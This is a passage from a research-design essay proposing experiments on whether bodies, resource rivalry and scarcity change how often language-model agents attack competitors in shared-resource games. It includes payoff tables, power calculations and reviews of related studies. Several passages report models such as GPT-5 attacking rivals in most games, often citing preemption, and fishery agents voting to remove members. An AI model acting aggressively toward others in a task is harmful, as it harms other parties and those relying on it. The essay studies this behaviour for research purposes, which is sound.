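| Rival, scarce | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Non-rival, scarce | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Either kind, plentiful | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Payoffs should match between the grid with ordinary apples and the queue, and between the grid with copied apples and the store. If attacking alone earned 4.5 points in the queue but only 4.0 on the grid, researchers could shorten the lockout slightly. They should do this before measuring how often agents attack, so that the result doesn't influence the adjustment.

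With a scarce rival resource, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The other conditions are stag hunts, because attacking is better only if the competitor also attacks. Agents then have a reason to attack out of fear but not out of greed. Attacking over a readable store could therefore be rational for an agent that expects to be attacked. Chupilkin's agents often cited preemption when explaining their choices.

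When the supply is plentiful, rival and non-rival resources have the same payoffs. If agents still attack more over the rival one, they may be misjudging the supply or reacting to how the prompt describes it.

Tests with simple programs can't show that the agents under study will get the same payoffs, because those agents may aim badly or waste apples. Researchers should also estimate the payoffs with trained agents, as Leibo and colleagues did for Gathering. The spread of the payoffs should be similar too, because conditions with the same average payoff can differ in risk.

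### What the regression estimates

A simple outcome to measure is whether one chosen agent attacks at its first opportunity. The experimenters could disable the beam and the lockout for the first 100 steps to give agents time to learn how quickly units arrive.

Let *B* be 1 for agents with bodies and 0 for agents without them, *R* be 1 for a rival resource and 0 for a non-rival one, and *S* be 1 for a scarce supply and 0 for a plentiful one. The expected attack rate, *Y*, is:

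*Y* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>B</sub>*B* + *β*<sub>R</sub>*R* + *β*<sub>S</sub>*S* + *β*<sub>BR</sub>*BR* + *β*<sub>BS</sub>*BS* + *β*<sub>RS</sub>*RS* + *β*<sub>BRS</sub>*BRS*

The table defines each coefficient and gives its value, in attacks per 100 opportunities, for the invented example in which bodies raise attacks from 34 to 40 when resources are rival and scarce.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
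|---|---|---|
| *β*<sub>0</sub> | Attack rate without bodies when the resource is non-rival and plentiful | 3 |
| *β*<sub>B</sub> | What a body adds when the resource is non-rival and plentiful | 1 |
| *β*<sub>R</sub> | What rivalry adds without bodies when the supply is plentiful | 5 |
| *β*<sub>S</sub> | What scarcity adds without bodies when the resource is non-rival | 2 |
| *β*<sub>BR</sub> | How much more a body adds if a plentiful resource is rival | 1 |
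| *β*<sub>BS</sub> | How much more a body adds if a non-rival resource is scarce | 0 |
| *β*<sub>RS</sub> | How much more rivalry adds without bodies if the supply is scarce | 24 |
| *β*<sub>BRS</sub> | How much more scarcity increases the effect of a body if the resource is rival | 4 |

*β*<sub>B</sub> is the effect of embodiment only when agents share a plentiful, non-rival resource. When the resource is rival and scarce, a body adds *β*<sub>B</sub> + *β*<sub>BR</sub> + *β*<sub>BS</sub> + *β*<sub>BRS</sub>, or 6 attacks. The average effect over all four kinds of resource is 2.5 attacks.

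Chupilkin used a regression of this kind that adjusted for each language model's own tendency to attack. Adding a third agent raised the chance of an attack by 16.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. But this average includes models that already attacked so often that their rates could barely rise. In the two-agent game, Claude Sonnet never attacked, while about 95% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, judging by the reported averages. The third agent raised Sonnet's rate by 30 points but could not have raised GPT-5's by more than about 5. Bodies might likewise seem to have little effect on a model that nearly always attacks. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect of bodies separately for each model and publish the rates for all eight conditions along with the coefficients.

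### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in where they predict a gap in attack rates between agents with and without bodies. In this table, a plus sign means agents with bodies attack more, and a zero means the rates are the same.

| Explanation | Rival, scarce | Rival, plentiful | Non-rival, scarce | Non-rival, plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies always matter | + | + | + | + |
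| Only rivalry matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bodies matter only under scarcity | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Bodies matter only when agents compete for something scarce | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If bodies always add the same amount of aggression, *β*<sub>B</sub> is positive and the other coefficients that involve bodies are zero. If only rivalry matters, every coefficient that involves bodies is zero, but agents attack more over rival resources both on the grid and in the queue. The payoff calculations suggest that most of this difference should appear when the supply is scarce, which would make *β*<sub>RS</sub> large. If bodies matter under any kind of scarcity, *β*<sub>BS</sub> is positive. If they matter only when agents compete for something scarce, *β*<sub>BRS</sub> is positive instead.

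Agents with bodies could also attack less, for example because aiming is hard, so the statistical tests should allow for effects in either direction.

### Why two levels of supply are too few

The benefit of attacking can rise and then fall as the supply grows, so testing two supply levels may miss the peak, or mislead if bodies move it. Suppose researchers don't replay the delays, and avatars can collect 0.15 apples per step while agents in the queue can collect 0.2. At a supply of 0.1, the payoff model gives both groups a net gain of 0.5 from attacking. At a supply of 0.2, the gain is 1.5 for the queue agents but 0.25 for the avatars. Researchers who test only the higher supply might conclude that bodies make agents more peaceful, when the avatars were slower and so had less use for a competitor's share.

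A better design would test perhaps eight levels of supply, from almost nothing to more than both agents could use, and plot aggression against supply for agents with and without avatars. If the two curves have the same shape but peak at different levels of supply, bodies have probably changed how scarce the resource is in practice. If the avatar curve is higher at every level, that would be better evidence that bodies themselves increase aggression.

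One supply level should exactly match what the agents can consume. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studied language models sharing an energy supply, included this condition and one with abundant energy to locate the boundary between enough and too little. Checking that agents can survive at each level is also useful. The *MicroVerse* (2026) simulation made water scarce by taking 1, 2 or 3 units from each agent per step. A simple program that navigated perfectly survived all 300 steps at these settings, so agents that died there could, at least in principle, have survived with better decisions.

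The direction of scarcity's effect on aggression is also uncertain. In *TerraLingua*, the aggression score was 0.093 with abundant food, higher than in most other conditions, but the food was also laid out differently. The highest score, 0.12, came from agents that could not perceive the objects other agents had made.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. To compare attack rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the approximate number in each condition is:

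*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The table applies the formula to the invented example. Its last two rows extend the formula to differences between differences by adding the variances of all the conditions involved.

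| Question | Difference to detect | Independent trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Does rivalry matter to agents without bodies under scarcity? | 5% against 34% | 26 |
| Do bodies matter when the resource is rival and scarce? | 34% against 40% | 1,010 |
| Do bodies matter more under scarcity when the resource is rival? | 6 points against 2 | 3,080, in four conditions |
| Is this increase larger for rival than for non-rival resources? | 4 points against 0 | 3,920, in all eight conditions |

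A small experiment could therefore detect the effect of rivalry and miss the effect of bodies. With 80 games per condition, the number Chupilkin ran, an experiment would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference between 34% and 40%, so failing to find it would not show that bodies have no effect. Even with 1,010 trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 percentage points on either side of the estimated difference.

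These numbers apply only if trials are independent. Within a single run, an agent may retaliate several times after being attacked, so one early shot can lead to many later ones. This could not happen in Chupilkin's games, which ended at the first attack, and the analysis counted each game as one observation. *MicroVerse* reports 225 agent histories, but they come from the same 25 characters in each of nine runs, so the paper describes them as repeated observations rather than independent draws.

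Repeated observations from the same run are still useful if the analysis accounts for the correlation between them. Suppose each run contains 40 opportunities to attack and the correlation between them is 0.2. They provide as much information as 40/(1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 4.5, independent opportunities. To distinguish an attack rate of 34% from one of 40%, researchers would need about 220 runs in each condition. If they treated all 40 opportunities as independent, they would wrongly conclude that about 25 runs in each condition were enough.

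For agents that learn by trial and error, each training run counts as one independent observation. A thousand test games with one trained pair of agents would measure that pair's behaviour very precisely, but another pair might have learned to behave differently. Experiments with language models need no new training, but repeated runs with one model show only how that model behaves. Calls to the model can also be expensive. Eight conditions with 1,010 runs each would require about 16 million calls if two agents chose an action at each of 1,000 steps. Stopping each run after the first opportunity to attack would eliminate most of these calls.

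### Confounds that remain

The conditions may also differ in how they present the same information. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks in different formats. On a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 out of 1 when the position was described in sentences, but 0.22 when it was given as a table of numbers. In a grid world, telling an agent its own position raised one model's score from 0.58 to 0.75 and lowered another's from 0.43 to 0.23. A text queue and a drawn map could therefore produce different attack rates because agents understood one better than the other.

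Using text for both groups would help separate the effect of presentation from that of embodiment, but it might put avatars at a disadvantage. Researchers could instead test both text and maps in every condition. For the queue and the store, the map would be decorative, with icons whose positions had no effect. If the decorative map made agents attack more, presentation would account for part of the apparent effect of embodiment.

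Attacks may also be harder to learn on a grid than in a queue. Giving the lockout the same success rate as the beam only partly solves this, because an avatar that never learns to aim will rarely discover that removing a rival is useful. One remedy is a single command that makes an avatar turn, aim and fire, with the same delay and success rate as before. Experimenters can also test whether agents are able to attack by instructing some of them to do so, without counting those trials as evidence of aggression. If agents in the queue follow the instruction and avatars can't, the two groups' attack rates aren't comparable.

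Each agent should also play alone, because poor harvesting can look like a response to competition. *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting* reports that most people harvested a spatial resource far from optimally even when nobody else was using it. How well they understood the instructions partly explained this.

Prompt wording is harder to match, because a beam and a lockout can't be described identically. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents managed a shared fishery and voted on laws that could remove a group member. Laws with a delayed removal passed nearly seven times as often as laws that named a victim, even when voters could see the code and described the removal themselves. The lockout should therefore take effect immediately and name its target, as firing a beam does. Both prompts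 could use the same neutral phrase, such as "stop the other agent from collecting for 25 steps".

Chupilkin argues that researchers can't be expected to show the same result for every possible prompt, because there is no definite set of prompts to sample from. That is reasonable for an experiment that changes only the number of players, but comparing a grid with a queue means changing the description of the whole task. Researchers should therefore write several versions of each prompt, assign them at random, and check whether the effect of embodiment varies more between versions than between conditions.

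An agent's past experience could also carry over into the test. *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* describes an experiment in which groups of four people collected tokens on a 20-by-20 grid. Some groups had three rounds with fast regrowth followed by three with slow regrowth, and others had the reverse, so researchers can compare groups at the same regrowth rate after different histories. The crossed training and testing described earlier would allow the same comparison for artificial agents.

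Researchers can't randomly assign a language model's original training data. That data may include descriptions of avatars that zap each other over apples, but probably not of agents that lock each other out of a store of records. Unfamiliar names for resources and actions would make a known game harder for the model to recognize. Testing several models would also help, though their training data may overlap.

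### The closest existing studies

A search found no experiment, with either artificial agents or people, that crosses bodies, rivalry and scarcity. It also found no laboratory study that ran the same commons in both an abstract and a spatial form. Some studies come close on one or two of the factors.

In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) crossed control of an avatar with the size of the rewards. They recruited 568 people online and paired them to play a game with two targets, one worth more than the other. If both players went to the same target, neither earned anything. In one version, players could change direction at any time. In the other, they chose a target at the start and watched their avatars travel there. The screen and avatar speed were the same in both versions.

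Pairs that could steer earned about 84% of the money available, compared with about 70% for those that could not. Increasing the gap between the rewards made a pair's behaviour more predictable from round to round, but only if they could steer. A study of only one version would have missed that the effect of stakes depended on the kind of control players had. But everyone had an avatar, nobody could attack, and the researchers didn't vary scarcity.

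Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, built artificial agents for the same game. The agents combined reinforcement learning with simple reflexes that drew them towards rewards and away from each other. The reflexes improved efficiency and fairness, which suggests that a body that can react quickly might sometimes reduce conflict.

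Experiments on shared resources have varied features other than embodiment. *Continuous Versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments* (Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) varied the timing of decisions by comparing people who could adjust their harvest continuously with people who chose in separate periods. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and colleagues, 2010) used a spatial resource and let some participants pay to fine others, which harms competitors but doesn't keep them away from the resource.

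Two experiments with people have varied rivalry, meaning whether taking a good deprives its owner of it, and their results differ. Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn't Steal a Car* (2026) describes a virtual world where players could take each other's seeds, which were rival, or copy each other's discs, which were non-rival. Players called taking seeds "stealing" and often told others to stop, but they did neither when discs were copied. However, in *Intrinsic adherence to law*, Bechtold, Gertsch and Schonger (2025) found no evidence in a theft game that people respected property less when it was non-rival. Both experiments concern how people treat property, whereas rivalry in the design proposed here changes what an attacker gains by removing a competitor, so neither result predicts how often agents would attack.

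The table summarizes the nearest studies, including several with language models.

| Study | Players | What varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and Goldstone | People with avatars | Control during a round, and stakes | Attacks, scarcity, players without avatars |
| Economist Writing Every Day | People with avatars | Rivalry | Players without avatars |
| DeScioli and Wilson | People with avatars | Layout of the food | Non-rival food, players without avatars |
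| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | Language models without bodies | Supply, and how a removal worked | Non-rival resources, agents with bodies |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Language models without bodies | Starting stock, and information | Agents with bodies |
| Abdurahman and colleagues | Language models in a virtual town | Two kinds of threat, and separation of the groups | A real shortage, agents without bodies |

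The fishery study is especially useful because it combines a means of exclusion with different degrees of scarcity. At one level, the fishery could barely support all five agents, and at another, it could not support them all through harvesting alone. Adding a version in which the agents had to move around a lake would let researchers compare agents with and without bodies.

DECIDE-SIM would also be fairly easy to adapt, since Mohammadi and Yavari already vary the supply of power in it. Replacing each move between rooms with a turn of waiting would remove location while preserving the delay. Both versions would need a way for one agent to keep another from using the shared battery, and a non-rival alternative in which each agent had its own battery.
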